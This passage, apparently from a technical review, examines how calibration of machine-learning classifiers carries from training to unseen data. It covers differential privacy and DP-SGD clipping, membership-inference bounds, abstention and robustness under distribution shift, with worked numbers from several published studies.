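The dependence on the number of bins comes from assuming the worst for every bin at once, although each prediction falls into only one. A proof step in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) avoids this: the calibration error of a fixed model differs between two distributions by at most twice their total variation distance. The same idea works here. Take one test that covers all the bins, and give each bin the sign of the model's calibration error on fresh data in that bin. This test has values between −1 and 1, so its average can differ by at most $2\delta$, and it follows that

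$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{fresh}}] \le \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}] + 2\delta$$

for any number of bins. This covers only the case where calibration is worse on fresh data, but that is the case people worry about, and ordinary distributional generalisation is enough for it.

Calibration error is an average, so the average advantage of a membership inference attack is the right measure for it. That average is a poor measure of privacy because it can hide a few exposed people. A model may therefore be as well calibrated on unseen data as on its training data even if an attacker can identify a few of its training examples.

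The tests have to use both the confidence and the true label. Suppose a model is right on 90% of training examples and 90% of fresh ones, but its confidence is 0.9 on the training examples and 0.8 on the fresh ones. The generalisation gap and the training ECE are both zero, yet the ECE on fresh data is 0.10. A test based only on correctness could not distinguish the two groups, but a threshold on confidence would separate them. Equal accuracy is therefore a weaker condition than indistinguishability, and it does not guarantee that calibration carries over to fresh data.

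### Differential privacy as a guarantee

Nobody can run every possible test, but differential privacy can rule them all out by proof. A training procedure $T$ is $(\epsilon, \delta_0)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ of the same size that differ in one example, and any set $K$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[T(S) \in K] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[T(S') \in K] + \delta_0$$

Smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta_0$ mean stronger privacy. Kulynych and colleagues prove that such a procedure has distributional generalisation at level

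$$\eta = \frac{e^{\epsilon} - 1 + 2\delta_0}{e^{\epsilon} + 1}$$

The proof compares a model's behavior on a random training example with its behavior on a fresh one. Both cases are equivalent to drawing an example $z$ and then training a model on $n$ examples. The training set includes $z$ in the first case and a different example $z'$ in the second, along with the same $n - 1$ others. Because the two sets differ in only one example, privacy makes any given model almost equally likely to result from either, so the probability of any answer from any test changes by at most $\eta$.

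With $\delta_0 = 0$, the formula gives 0.05 for $\epsilon = 0.1$, 0.46 for $\epsilon = 1$ and more than 0.999 for $\epsilon = 8$. An older and simpler conversion, $e^{\epsilon} - 1 + \delta_0$, already exceeds 1 at $\epsilon = 1$, so it gives no useful limit there. Kulynych and colleagues also show that the formula is the tightest possible limit on how much one example can change the distribution of models, because some private procedures reach it exactly.

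For the strong form, the guarantee weakens to $4\eta$ and requires at least $2/\eta^2$ training examples. Guaranteeing a calibration difference of at most 0.05 with ten bins would require $\eta = 0.00125$, which means an $\epsilon$ of about 0.0025 and at least 1.28 million examples. The one-sided bound needs only $\epsilon \approx 0.05$, but this is still far stricter than the values from 2 to 12 that Kulynych and colleagues report for one of their image experiments. At those values, the theorem allows large differences between calibration on training data and on fresh data, so any evidence that the two are close comes from measurement rather than from the privacy guarantee.

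### Good and bad calibration carry over alike

The theorem concerns the difference between a model's behaviour on training data and on unseen data, so bad behaviour carries over as reliably as good. The toy model that is always 99% confident but right only 70% of the time is equally miscalibrated on both. The traffic-sign models that almost entirely resisted the likelihood ratio attack are probably a real example. They seemed underconfident on test data, and their average loss was nearly the same on training and test data, which suggests that the underconfidence carried over from training.

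Calibration on fresh data therefore needs two things, and Carrell and colleagues separate them with a simple inequality:

$$\mathrm{TestECE} \le \mathrm{TrainECE} + \big| \mathrm{TestECE} - \mathrm{TrainECE} \big|$$

This decomposition holds for any two numbers. It is useful because it separates how well training calibrates the model on the examples it learns from and how much of that calibration is lost on new ones. Indistinguishability limits only the second part. Carrell and colleagues make one empirical claim about each part. The first is that training ECE is close to zero, and the second is that the difference in ECE is no larger than the difference in error. Both claims apply to networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label.

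Carrell and colleagues tested the claims on CIFAR-5m, a collection of about six million artificial images. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and another network labelled them. The main experiments trained networks to tell cars from trucks. One network trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs, enough to fit them almost perfectly. A second trained on new images in every epoch, about a million in all. The experiments used no data augmentation (random changes to the images during training), because the aim was to compare a network that could easily overfit with one that could not.

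The network that reused its images went through three stages:

- **Up to about batch 1,000**, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although its test error was still above 20% for part of this time. It was often wrong, but its confidence reflected that.
- **From about batch 1,000**, test error kept falling while test ECE rose. Most of its predictions now had a confidence of 0.9 or more.
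- **By batch 4,032**, its training error and training ECE were near zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error.

In the final stage, the network labels every training example correctly and can reduce cross-entropy further only by pushing its confidence towards 1. If its confidence also reaches 1 on test images, its test ECE equals its test error. For example, if it is wrong on 10% of them, its average confidence is 1 and its accuracy is 0.9, so its ECE is 0.1.

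The network that always received new images had a test ECE of at most about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. Carrell and colleagues also trained eight networks on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, and final test ECE rose roughly in line with final test error. Across several network designs, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, the train-test difference in ECE stayed below the train-test difference in error throughout training. In an appendix, they report similar patterns with ten classes and 25,000 images.

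This is good evidence that a small generalisation gap and good calibration on familiar data often occur together in ordinary training. It is less direct evidence about indistinguishability, because the experiments measured accuracy and calibration but included no membership tests. Carrell and colleagues also could not specify how widely their two claims hold, or how close to zero the training ECE should be.

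### When training calibrates a network

There is a theoretical reason to expect a low training ECE. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, use a version of calibration error without bins, for yes-or-no tasks:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{h} \; \mathbb{E}\big[ h(f(X)) \, (Y - f(X)) \big]$$

The supremum runs over functions $h$ that take values between −1 and 1 and change gradually with the model's output. A small change in confidence therefore never causes a jump, whereas in a binned ECE it can move a prediction into another bin. They build on an earlier result:

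$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2 \le \mathrm{pGap}(f) \le 2\, \mathrm{smCE}(f)$$

Here pGap is the largest reduction in squared error that a gradually changing correction to the model's outputs could achieve. If pGap on the training data is only 0.0004, the smooth calibration error there is at most 0.02. An easy correction would improve a badly calibrated model, but a large network can usually make that correction itself, so thorough training on a suitable loss should leave little to correct.

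*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) tracked calibration throughout training on CIFAR-10, using a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units. With cross-entropy, the expected calibration error on the training data started small, rose, and later fell again. This qualifies Carrell and colleagues' account, in which networks stay calibrated on their training data throughout training. A network stopped when this error is high may be miscalibrated even on examples it has seen many times.

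With squared error as the loss, training ECE rose and then stayed high because the networks were underconfident. Morosini and colleagues attribute this to squared error not being a proper scoring rule, meaning a loss that rewards reporting the true probability. That can't be the whole explanation, because squared error is proper when applied to probabilities, and Futami and Nitanda use it as a standard example. The way the network's outputs are converted to probabilities presumably matters. Other departures from plain cross-entropy can also leave a network miscalibrated on its training data, including label smoothing, which trains towards softened labels, and the clipping and noise of DP-SGD.

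Morosini and colleagues also explain why training ECE can vanish while test ECE stays high. Their explanation uses the margin $m$, which is the network's raw score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. A positive margin means a correct prediction. Once every training example has a positive margin, they prove that

$$\frac{1}{K}\, Q \le \mathrm{ECE} \le (K - 1)\, Q, \qquad Q = \text{the average of } e^{-m} \text{ over the training examples,}$$

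where $K$ is the number of labels. With ten labels and a margin of 10 on every example, $Q$ is about 0.000045 and the training ECE is at most 0.0004. Larger margins push it lower still. On test data, though, every misclassified example has a negative margin, and training never sees those examples and so does nothing to correct them. If just 1% of test examples have a margin of −5, they alone add about 1.5 to $Q$. The upper bound is then far above 1, so it no longer limits the ECE at all.

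An optimiser called Muon gave the most extreme result. It produced unusually large margins on the training data, and training ECE fell almost to zero while test ECE stayed high. In a separate experiment with a deeper network, Muon reached 80.3% test accuracy with a test ECE of 0.065. When Morosini and colleagues changed the loss to favour margins that persist under small changes to the image, accuracy was 81.7% and test ECE fell to 0.019. These results are consistent with Carrell and colleagues' bound, which allows a large difference between training and test ECE when a network fits its training data almost perfectly but is wrong on a fifth of the test data. A near-zero training ECE therefore doesn't indicate good calibration on unseen data when the model treats its training examples differently from others.

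### Guarantees that do not start from privacy

Futami and Nitanda bound the loss of calibration without assuming differential privacy. They show that smooth calibration error on fresh data is at most its value on the training data plus a term that grows with the richness of the model class and shrinks with the number of examples. For kernel boosting, which builds a model by adding a correction in each round, the bound on the training term falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, while the richness term grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Training for too long therefore weakens the guarantee, which is consistent with Carrell and colleagues' experiment, where test ECE fell and then rose.

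Halving the guaranteed calibration error takes about four times as many examples for boosted decision trees and sixteen times as many for kernel boosting, ignoring logarithmic factors. The results cover only yes-or-no tasks, and those for kernel boosting and two-layer networks assume that some function separates the two classes of training examples by a clear margin. Futami and Nitanda consider this assumption strong and say that their bounds may be loose. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for training with a penalty on large weights.

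A different approach is closer to membership inference. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, imagine $n$ pairs of examples, with a coin flip deciding which example of each pair goes into the training set. They then ask how much the difference in ECE between the chosen and the unchosen examples reveals about the coin flips. If $I$ is that amount of information and $B$ is the number of bins, then for yes-or-no tasks

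$$\mathbb{E}\,\big| \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} \big| \le \sqrt{\frac{8\,(I + B \ln 2)}{n}}$$

Even when the difference gives no information, so that $I = 0$, the bound is 0.087 for 20,000 examples and 27 bins, and 0.144 for 4,000 examples and 15 bins. This remainder comes from estimating calibration on a finite sample, and it grows only with the square root of the number of bins. Futami and Fujisawa recommend using about $n^{1/3}$ bins. In their experiments with image networks, the bound fell below 1 when the number of bins was suitable. ECE cannot exceed 1, so a bound below 1 rules out some values, but it is usually much larger than the differences that matter in practice.

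### Small groups and shifted inputs

All of these guarantees are about averages over the training distribution, and a small average difference can hide a large one within a group. Suppose no membership test has an advantage above 0.02, and consider a group that makes up 5% of the data. One possible test answers "member" only when an example belongs to the group and the model is right about it. Its true positive rate is 0.05 times the model's accuracy on the group's training examples, and its false positive rate is 0.05 times its accuracy on fresh ones. The two rates differ by at most 0.02, so the accuracies differ by at most

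$$\frac{0.02}{0.05} = 0.4$$

Without violating the bound, the model could report 95% confidence on everyone in the group and be right about 95% of the group's training examples but only 55% of its unseen ones. Calibration error within the group would then rise from 0 on training data to 0.40 on unseen data, while the ECE over all the data might rise by only 0.02.

A proof of privacy gives much stronger assurance here than a record of failed membership tests. Kulynych and colleagues show that if replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of trained models by at most 0.02, the expected difference between training and unseen data is at most 0.02 in every group, however small, provided the training set contains at least one member of the group. This holds because the argument still works when the original example and its replacement come from the same group. The model may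 still perform poorly on that group. In one of their experiments on photographs of celebrities, a privately trained network correctly classified about 41% of the blond men in its training data and 29% of those in the test data.

A difference within a small group matters more if that group becomes more common after deployment. If the 5% group becomes half of all cases, a difference of 0.4 within it adds 0.2 to the overall difference instead of 0.02. More generally, if no kind of example becomes more than $r$ times as common as it was in training, the model's accuracy after deployment differs from its accuracy on training data reweighted to match the new mix by at most $r$ times the original limit. This reweighting requires knowing the new mix and having training examples of every kind in it.

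No value of $r$ is large enough for inputs that the training distribution never produces. Two models that give identical answers on every clear photograph are equally hard to attack, but in fog one can be accurate and calibrated while the other is confidently wrong. The total variation inequality helps only with slight shifts. If the distance between the old and new distributions is 0.05, a fixed model's ECE changes by at most 0.10. But if a classifier can reliably tell a new hospital's scans from the old ones, the distance is close to 1 and the bound is close to 2, which is useless because ECE cannot exceed 1.

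Distributional generalisation extends to shifts that a developer can simulate. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a model's loss on an example with added noise is still a function of the original example and the model. The average loss on noisy training images must therefore be close to the average loss on equally noisy unseen images, and the same reasoning applies to calibration. A developer could blur the training images, find an ECE of 0.30 and expect about the same on blurred unseen images from the same source. Scans from a new hospital may differ in ways that nobody knows how to simulate, so the developer would need labelled scans from that hospital to measure calibration there.

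## Models trained with differential privacy

Differential privacy is designed to hide whether an example was in the training data, so models trained with it are a direct test of the three claims. These models behave alike on training and unseen data, but that behaviour may be good or bad. Experiments are needed to determine whether their confidence is calibrated and whether they stay accurate when the data distribution shifts.

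### What the privacy parameter limits

The definition compares training sets that differ in one example. Take any membership test and one particular photograph. Let $\mathrm{TPR}$ be the probability that the test answers "member" when the photograph was in the training set, and $\mathrm{FPR}$ the probability that it does so when another photograph took its place. If training is $(\epsilon, \delta_0)$-differentially private, then

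$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\epsilon}\, \mathrm{FPR} + \delta_0 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - \mathrm{FPR} \le e^{\epsilon} (1 - \mathrm{TPR}) + \delta_0$$

The second inequality is the same condition for the answer "non-member". The allowance $\delta_0$ lets the guarantee fail slightly, and researchers usually keep it no larger than one divided by the number of training examples. Adding the two inequalities gives the limit on membership advantage that Kulynych and colleagues proved. With $\delta_0 = 0$, the limits are:

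| $\epsilon$ | Highest possible advantage | Most members a test can catch at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 0.9993 | 99.97% |

At $\epsilon = 3$ the limit on the advantage is nearly useless, but the limit on confident identification is still somewhat useful. The likelihood ratio attack identified 8.4% of members on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, four times the most that any test could identify at $\epsilon = 3$. At $\epsilon = 8$ neither limit rules out anything of interest. However, *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) notes from earlier work that real attacks fall well short of what the proof allows. The training examples of a model trained at $\epsilon = 8$ may therefore still be hard to identify.

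The same inequality limits memorisation. Suppose networks are trained privately with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta_0 = 0$. If those trained without a strange photograph label it correctly 5% of the time, those trained with it can do so at most 14% of the time.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. DP-SGD changes this in two places. Each step works as follows:

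1. Draw a random batch of about $B$ training examples and compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each.
2. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a threshold $C$ shrinks to length $C$, and shorter ones stay as they are.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise $\xi$.
4. Move the parameters $\theta$ against the result, with step size $\gamma$.

As a formula, this is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma \left[ \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \xi \right], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2 C^2}{B^2} I\right)$$

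With $C = 0.1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fiftieth of its size. Clipping limits each example's contribution to the sum to at most $C$, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, added to that sum, hides a contribution of that size. Because the noise scales with $C$, the privacy of a step depends on the noise multiplier $\sigma$ and on how the batch is drawn, but not on $C$. Each step reveals a little more about the training data, so $\epsilon$ grows with the length of training. After training, anyone can process the model further without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as they don't use the training data again.

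### Calibration on familiar data

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* that private training makes overconfidence worse. They note that one would naturally expect it to help if memorisation caused overconfidence. They started from networks that others had pretrained on public data. For text, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, with DP-SGD. For images, they trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed pretrained network. All the private models in the table have $\epsilon = 8$.

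| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private | ECE, ordinary | ECE, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 83.0% | 79.5% | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 70.4% | 68.4% | 0.106 | 0.130 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 82.5% | 75.8% | 0.035 | 0.154 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 86.4% | 82.8% | 0.070 | 0.166 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 91.4% | 85.0% | 0.028 | 0.149 |
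| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 90.4% | 86.9% | 0.089 | 0.130 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 93.2% | 89.2% | 0.043 | 0.105 |

The private model has a higher ECE than the ordinary model on every task. The difference is only 0.011 on CIFAR-10, but the private model's ECE is more than five times as high on QNLI and more than four times as high on Food101.

On the four language tasks, the private models' ECE almost equals their error rate. The private QNLI model, for example, is wrong on 15.0% of examples and has an ECE of 0.149. The two numbers are this close when a model is nearly 100% confident in every prediction, and the confidence histograms that Zhang and colleagues plotted for MNLI show this pattern. These models closely resemble the toy model that is always 99% confident and right 70% of the time.

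Models trained with differential privacy can treat training and test data similarly and still be poorly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues measured ECE and loss on QNLI's training and test data throughout training. The differences between the two sets were smaller for the private model than for the ordinary one, but the private model's ECE was high on both. Ordinary networks tend to be calibrated on their training data and less so on new data.

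### How clipping makes a model overconfident

A model with one parameter is enough to show how clipping can do this. Suppose the model gives every input the same probability $p$ of "yes", and 80% of the true answers are "yes". Under cross-entropy, each "yes" example pushes the model's raw score up with strength $1 - p$, and each "no" example pushes it down with strength $p$. Training settles where the pushes balance:

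$$0.8\,(1 - p) = 0.2\,p, \quad \text{so } p = 0.8$$

The model is calibrated. Now clip every push at 0.1. The "no" examples, which the model gets badly wrong, can no longer push with full strength, and the balance becomes

$$0.8\,(1 - p) = 0.2 \times 0.1, \quad \text{so } p = 0.975$$

The model still answers "yes" every time and is right 80% of the time, but its ECE has risen from 0 to 0.175. With a clipping threshold of 0.01, $p$ would be 0.9975. Clipping reduces the influence of the examples that would have kept the model's confidence down. The noise averages to zero, so it does not shift this balance.

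The ablations by Zhang and colleagues, which change one part of training at a time, fit this account. On artificial data with two features, they held $\epsilon$ at 8 and raised the clipping threshold from 0.1 to 1, then 10. Accuracy barely changed, while calibration improved substantially. For RoBERTa on MNLI, a higher threshold lowered ECE only slightly. Removing clipping but keeping the noise lowered ECE dramatically and also raised accuracy, though the resulting model has no privacy guarantee.

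Private models are overconfident even when the task lacks clear-cut answers. Zhang and colleagues replaced 60% or 80% of the MNLI training labels with random ones. With three possible labels, even an ideal classifier could then be at most about 60% confident, but the private models' confidence was still near 100%.

Lower accuracy does not explain most of the private model's higher ECE, although less accurate models are often worse calibrated. When Zhang and colleagues stopped ordinary training early, at an accuracy within one percentage point of the private model's, most of the difference in ECE remained. Methods that reduce overfitting do not reproduce the private model's worse calibration either. An ordinary MNLI model stopped after two epochs had 84.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.070 for the standard run, so reduced overfitting went with better calibration, as is usually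 expected.

One ordinary run with the default settings, which appears three times in the comparison, doesn't fit the pattern. Its ECE of 0.187 is higher than its error rate of 13.2%, so overconfidence alone can't explain it. Either the model was underconfident on some inputs or the figure is a misprint.

### Recalibrating a private model

If clipping causes the miscalibration, it should be possible to correct the confidences without giving up privacy. Zhang and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data and trained the model on the rest with DP-SGD. They then used DP-SGD again on the reserved data to fit a small correction to the model's raw scores. The correction was either temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a single number, or Platt scaling, which here multiplies them by fitted weights and adds an offset. Because each example is used in only one stage, the whole procedure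 has the same $\epsilon$ as each stage.

Private Platt scaling reduced the CIFAR-10 model's ECE from 0.090 to 0.012, the QNLI model's from 0.149 to 0.031 and the Food101 model's from 0.154 to 0.055. Across the seven tasks, the two corrections cut ECE by a factor of 3.1 on average. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most, mainly because the model had less training data. Fitting the temperature without privacy gave almost identical results, so the noise added in this last stage had almost no effect.

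Two models with the same privacy guarantee can therefore have very different calibration, and the training method, not privacy itself, causes the poor calibration. The recalibrated CIFAR-10 model beats the ordinary model's 0.079, but Zhang and colleagues did not recalibrate the ordinary model, so the comparison doesn't show that private models end up better calibrated than ordinary ones.

Recalibration can also fail. On SUN397 at $\epsilon = 3$, private Platt scaling left ECE at 0.28, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.018. Platt scaling fits many more parameters, and the noise probably overwhelmed them.

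### Abstaining when unsure

People often use a model's answer when its confidence is high and pass the remaining cases to a person. This requires wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones, which is a different property from calibration. With two labels, temperature scaling never changes which of two predictions has the higher confidence, so it can calibrate a model without improving the selection of cases to pass to a person.

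Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023), in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, tested this on four image datasets. They trained networks without privacy and at $\epsilon$ = 7, 3 and 1, repeated each experiment with five random seeds, and compared six ways of deciding when to abstain. Because private models are also less accurate, they compared each model with an ideal abstainer of the same accuracy. If a model is right on a fraction $a$ of all inputs and answers a fraction $c$ of them, its accuracy on the inputs it answers can be at most

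$$1 \ \text{ if } c \le a, \qquad \frac{a}{c} \ \text{ if } c > a$$

A model with 80% accuracy could at best answer 80% of inputs without a mistake. If it answered 90%, its accuracy on those inputs could be at most 0.8/0.9, or 89%. The score is the average shortfall from this ideal over all values of $c$, so lower is better. The table gives the scores when models abstain on inputs where their confidence is low. The last column shows what share of inputs a private model can answer with the best tested method while matching the ordinary model's accuracy.

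| Dataset | No privacy | $\epsilon = 7$ | $\epsilon = 3$ | $\epsilon = 1$ | Share answered at $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.019 | 0.105 | 0.133 | 0.205 | 4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 59% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.109 | 30% |

Scores get worse (higher) as privacy gets stricter. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that privacy harms abstention more than the loss of accuracy explains, but their score, which is meant to remove the effect of accuracy, does not do so completely. A model with accuracy $a$ that abstains at random has an expected score of $a \ln(1/a)$, which is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.31 at 60%. Part of the increase on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from lower accuracy.

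The best method overall saves copies of the network during a single training run and abstains when the earlier copies disagree with the final one. This uses no extra privacy budget, whereas training five separate networks and combining their answers splits the budget, leaving roughly $\epsilon/\sqrt{5}$ for each network.

A small artificial example gives stronger evidence that abstention gets worse even when accuracy is equal. Rabanser and colleagues drew 1,000 points of one class from around the origin and a single point of the other class from far away. An ordinary logistic regression classified the distant point correctly, but all the private versions misclassified it. Their confidence in the wrong answer rose as $\epsilon$ fell from 7 to 1, so someone relying on confidence would have been least likely to catch the error in the most private model.

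Part of this failure is unavoidable because, at a small $\epsilon$, no private method can learn much from the label of one isolated point. But privacy does not require a model to be confident far from its training data. A logistic regression becomes more confident the further an input lies from its decision boundary, but a different kind of model could assign low confidence to inputs far from its training data. Some researchers even use private training to detect outliers.

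### Calibration and accuracy on shifted language tasks

Everything above concerns inputs from the training distribution, apart from differences in how they are sampled. Zhang and colleagues also tested their language models on other datasets without further training. HANS, SciTail, RTE and WNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and MRPC tests whether it can recognize paraphrases. The sentence pairs in HANS are designed to mislead models that rely on superficial cues such as shared words. For the QNLI model, the task changes as well as the text.

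| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private | ECE, ordinary | ECE, private | ECE, private with Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI → HANS | 66.8% | 52.0% | 0.269 | 0.479 | 0.348 |
| MNLI → SciTail | 78.5% | 77.6% | 0.135 | 0.217 | 0.109 |
| MNLI → RTE | 79.1% | 74.4% | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.152 |
| MNLI → WNLI | 50.7% | 45.1% | 0.468 | 0.549 | 0.442 |
| QNLI → HANS | 53.8% | 50.5% | 0.197 | 0.493 | 0.324 |
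| QNLI → SciTail | 74.5% | 72.9% | 0.069 | 0.267 | 0.083 |
| QNLI → RTE | 52.0% | 56.6% | 0.304 | 0.441 | 0.258 |
| QNLI → WNLI | 54.9% | 47.2% | 0.244 | 0.522 | 0.346 |
| QQP → MRPC | 72.6% | 74.8% | 0.264 | 0.252 | 0.125 |

The private model was less accurate in seven of the nine cases and had the higher ECE in eight. Its ECE is within 0.01 of its error rate in every row, so it evidently stayed almost fully confident while making many more mistakes. For the same reason, its ECE was slightly lower on MRPC, the one exception, where it made slightly fewer mistakes.

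Zhang and colleagues describe the differences between private and ordinary models as smaller under shift. The ratios between their ECEs are smaller, because the ordinary models also become badly calibrated, but the absolute difference is larger than on the original task in six of the nine cases.

Platt scaling improved the private model's ECE in every row, even though it was fitted only on familiar data. The scaled ECE still ranges from 0.08 to 0.44, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 on the three original tasks. A correction that works on familiar data therefore does not guarantee calibration elsewhere.

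### Hospital records, fog and adversarial inputs

Earlier theoretical work suggested that private training should make models more robust to shift, and Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this on hospital records. They used data from 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict death, a stay of more than three days, and treatment with drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained models on one year's records and compared performance on that year with performance on later years. Patients and practices changed gradually, and the hospital also replaced its record-keeping software between 2008 and 2009.

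Suriyakumar and colleagues found no significant correlation between the level of privacy and robustness to these changes. Performance generally fell at the software change with or without privacy. The exception was predicting death, where the most private models were more stable between 2007 and 2009. For the logistic regression, they suggest this happened because clipping limits the influence of each training patient, and in 2009 many training patients had a harmful influence on the predictions.

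However, stability means little in a model that has learned almost nothing. For predicting death, private training reduced the logistic regression's AUC from 0.82 to 0.60 and the neural network's from 0.79 to 0.53. Guessing gives 0.5, so the neural network's AUC could hardly fall further. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the loss of accuracy was too extreme for a firm conclusion about robustness. Their milder privacy setting adds little evidence because its $\epsilon$ was above 100,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that privacy improves robustness, but it is only weak evidence against it.

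Handwritten digits allow a cleaner comparison, because private training lowers accuracy only slightly on them. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained the same small network with and without DP-SGD, at an $\epsilon$ below 5. On clean digits, accuracy was 96.5% for the private network and 99.1% for the ordinary one. On MNIST-C, a set of digits with artificial corruptions, average accuracy was 74.7% for the private network and 90.7% for the ordinary one, so the gap grew from 2.6 points to 16.

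The loss of accuracy from private training depended heavily on the type of corruption. In simulated fog, accuracy was 27.0% with privacy and 91.6% without, and changes in brightness and simulated frost did similar harm. For several kinds of noise and for image compression, the difference stayed close to the original 2.6 points. Average accuracy on corrupted digits fell from 77.4% to 73.5% when the noise multiplier used in training rose from 0.7 to 1.5.

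Results were mixed on adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to fool the model. Under a moderate attack that refined its changes over 40 steps, accuracy was 60.9% for the private network and 80.4% for the ordinary one. But when Tursynbek and colleagues raised the clipping threshold well above 1, which also increases the noise, private networks resisted strong single-step attacks better than the ordinary network did. They report this benefit only for single-step attacks, and a network that withstands those can still fail against an attack with many steps.

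### Rare groups

A rare group that becomes common is already in the training data, unlike fog, so the guarantee that the model behaves the same way on training and test data still applies to it. Kulynych and colleagues measured accuracy on the group where a model does worst. On photographs of celebrities, the difference between training and test accuracy for that group shrank as privacy became stricter, as their theory predicts. Accuracy for the group could still be low, so they tried to raise it during training.

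Their method, DP-IS-SGD, adds importance sampling to DP-SGD so that training draws examples from rare groups more often. In an ordinary large network this often achieves little, because the network fits the rare examples anyway and its success on them does not carry over to new ones. With private training, an improvement on the training data should carry over. At $\epsilon$ between 2 and 12, DP-IS-SGD narrowed the accuracy gap between groups on the celebrity photographs by 40 to 60 percentage points compared with plain DP-SGD, but average accuracy fell by about 8 points.

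Kulynych and colleagues then compared DP-IS-SGD with non-private methods on five datasets. The table shows each method's accuracy on the worst group. The second column is for importance sampling with a penalty on large weights, and the last is for adding noise to the gradients without clipping them, which gives no privacy guarantee.

| Dataset | Importance sampling, weight penalty | DP-IS-SGD | Importance sampling, gradient noise |
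|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (celebrities) | 82.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% |
| UTKFace (faces) | 85.8% | 82.5% | 85.5% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 70.6% | 51.4% | 71.0% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 64.3% | 70.4% | 71.9% |
| MNLI | 70.4% | 72.3% | 70.8% |

The private method, DP-IS-SGD, beat the weight penalty on three datasets and lost to it on two, by 19 points on the species photographs. These results show that a private model can also be accurate on rare groups, but not that privacy alone produces that accuracy, because DP-IS-SGD also requires a group label for each training example.

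Gradient noise without clipping did at least as well as the private method on four of the five datasets, counting a 1.1-point difference on CelebA as a tie. It also helped in adversarial training, where a network learns from deliberately altered images. On CIFAR-10, it cut the difference between training and test accuracy on such images from about 30 points to less than 10, and a small amount of noise also raised the test accuracy. So gradient noise, one ingredient of private training, can sometimes improve robustness when the full privacy guarantee isn't required.

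A theoretical account of why plain DP-SGD neglects rare groups comes from Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*. For a small image network, they prove an upper bound on each group's test loss. The part of the bound that comes from privacy noise is proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\gamma_g \, \Lambda_g \, F_g}$$

Here $m$ is the number of neurons per class, and $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the training data. $\Lambda_g$ decreases as clipping shrinks the group's gradients more, and $F_g$ is the strength of the group's distinctive features divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Halving a group's share doubles this term. Xu and Chen also prove that an upper bound on loss under adversarial attack grows with the noise, but this does not prove that the loss itself grows.

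### Private training on top of public pretraining

Many of the weakest private models learned everything from noisy gradients, so the obvious remedy is to pretrain on public data. The privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. Pretraining can recover much of the lost accuracy, but it does not remove the overconfidence that clipping causes. The overconfident image and language models that Zhang and colleagues studied all started from pretrained networks.

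Private fine-tuning also changes the pretrained model. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examined GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, after fine-tuning at $\epsilon$ = 8 and 16. The private versions stayed closer to the original model than an ordinary fine-tuned version did. But their predictions moved further from the original's on unseen text about the fine-tuning topics than on text from pretraining, which indicates that they had learned from the new data.

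How much pretraining helps depends on how similar the pretraining and fine-tuning data are. Xu and Chen pretrained networks on upright images, then fine-tuned them privately at $\epsilon = 3$ and tested them on images rotated by a fixed angle. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91% with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 43% at 45 degrees. For digits, it fell only from 99% to 94%. Their theory implies that pretraining on sufficiently different data can be worse than no pretraining.

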